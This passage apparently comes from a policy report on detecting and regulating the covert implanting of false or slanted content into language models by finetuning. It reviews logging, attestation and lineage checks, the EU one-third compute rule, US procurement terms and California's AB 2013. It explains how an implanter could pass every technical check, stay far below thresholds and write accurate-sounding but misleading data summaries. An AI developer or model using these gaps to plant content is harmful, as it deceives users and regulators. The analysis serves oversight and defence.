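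Logging training itself is more expensive. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the weights, the data and the random numbers at every step, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. As a rough calculation, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens at 16 million per step takes about 940,000 steps, and saving 140 gigabytes of weights at each step would fill about 130 petabytes. A finetune on 40 million tokens at 16,000 per step takes only 2,500 steps and would fill 350 terabytes, or far less if the log saves just the adapter. A company could therefore probably afford a complete record of finetuning even if it couldn't afford one of pretraining.

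Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures also slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. They propose, for example, dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of them. They warn that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system. Forethought points out that companies may also have to start building systems to record all training data well before they need them.

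None of these controls does much against executives who want the change. The company can partly address this by sending a hash of the log to an outside body every day. The company could still record a dishonest decision as routine, but it couldn't rewrite the entry later without the outside body noticing.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who published the files, and that nobody has changed them since | What the publisher inserted before signing | Someone who alters the files at a repository or host |
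| Attestation | Which program, original model and data produced the weights | Whether the data were honest | A contractor or host that adds or swaps data, unless it can tamper with the chip |
| Proof of training data | That the declared data produced the weights | Whether the data were honest; additions in stretches that nobody repeats | A contractor or developer that misstates its data |
| Lineage test | Which earlier model this one descends from | What anyone has changed since | A company that hides which model it started from |
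| Log and joint approval | Who changed the data or the model, and when | Whether the people in charge approved something dishonest | An employee acting alone, or an intruder |

An operator that implants content in its own product can pass every check in the table as long as nobody reads its finetuning data. It has little reason to share that data voluntarily, so whether anyone sees it depends mostly on the law and on what customers can demand in a contract.

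### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops and markets it, to document how the model was trained and publish a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, they do so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Most finetuning will fall below this threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

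For the 70-billion-weight model above, a third of the original computing is

6.3 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The finetune that implants a false fact takes 1.7 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, which is 125,000 times less than the threshold. Using a smaller model doesn't change this ratio, because the number of parameters, P, is a factor in the compute for both the original training and the modification, and so cancels out. The modifier therefore crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which in this case is 5 trillion tokens. A company could implant 125,000 separate falsehoods, each with its own 80,000 documents, before reaching the threshold.

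If anything, this estimate is too high, because the formula assumes that training adjusts every weight, and LoRA takes roughly a third less computation. A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took has to use a fixed threshold instead. For most models this is a third of 10²³ operations, about 2,000 times more than the finetune. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the fixed threshold is 100 times higher.

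If Cursor used three times as much computing for Composer 2 as Moonshot used for the original model, it exceeded the Commission's threshold by a factor of nine. Cursor would then count as the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU, but its duties would cover only the modification, including the new sources of training data.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that small companies could adapt models without heavy paperwork. That is reasonable, since a finetune that corrects a shop's product names needs little oversight. But the amount of computing used is a poor guide to whether a change is deceptive. Inserting a false claim about one drug needn't change a model's generality or capabilities, so it would probably escape both the numerical threshold and the underlying test.

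The one-third rule and the rest of the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A company that builds a product on a finetuned model may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. The original developer is already a provider, so it can't use the rule to avoid disclosure. Its summary has to cover the content used to train its model, but it could accurately describe 40,000 slanted articles as "news" without revealing the slant.

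The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may matter more than the paperwork in cases of covert implantation, since an employee who saw the finetuning data can explain what the data were for.

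### Terms for selling models to the US government

The US government has set rules for the language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI". The Office of Management and Budget's guidance on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), requires agencies' contracts for language models to include two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because it exempts judgments that users can see, the second principle comes close to a ban on covertly implanting political content.

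Checking this is another matter. Agencies must ask vendors for four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. None of these would normally reveal a single planted claim. Agencies may ask for more if they think the use requires it, including:

- what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy;
- any training that took place outside the United States;
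- any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules;
- any finetuning, system prompts or filters added by a vendor that didn't develop the model.

The last item is what a customer would need to know about a model like Composer 2, but it is optional. OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as weights. An agency that follows this advice has to rely on the vendor's description, because most comparisons between a finetuned model and its original require the weights.

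The rules also don't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there. Agencies don't have to apply them to models obtained under a free open-source licence either, and OMB only advises checking such models before use. The mandatory rules therefore don't cover an official who downloads an unfamiliar finetune from a public repository, where a customer knows least about what happened to the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

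Agencies have been turning the memo into their own contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory department-wide policy in May. Early in the year, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that went further than OMB in several ways. It would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used, to use only American systems without foreign components, and to supply on request any existing documents on known biases, including commercial ones such as advertising and endorsements. It would also have let the government run its own tests on the system at any time.

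Under that draft, a contractor that relied on Composer 2 without knowing its origin could have broken the rule on foreign components. The mention of commercial bias would have filled a gap, since a model can favour one supplier's products without being partisan or ideological. GSA revised the draft after public comments, so it doesn't settle what contractors must now do. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the new version around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had asked for, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

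### California's law on training data

California's Assembly Bill 2013 comes closer to covering small finetunes. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data online. The law sets no minimum amount of computing. Someone who substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and substantial modification includes finetuning that materially changes how the system works or performs.

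The word "materially" leaves some room for argument. A company that changed what a model says about one drug could claim that the system's overall performance is unchanged, and benchmark scores would support that claim. A court might disagree if the product was a medical chatbot and patients had relied on the changed answer.

A company that accepts that the law applies must give a high-level description of its datasets, including their sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. It doesn't have to publish the data. In the cake example, the company could write that it finetuned the model on about 40,000 synthetic documents about baking, generated in-house to improve the model's knowledge of cooking. The number and subject would be correct, so a reader would know to test the model on baking. Only the stated purpose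 would be false, and the reader would have to notice that the model gives the wrong oven temperature to suspect it.
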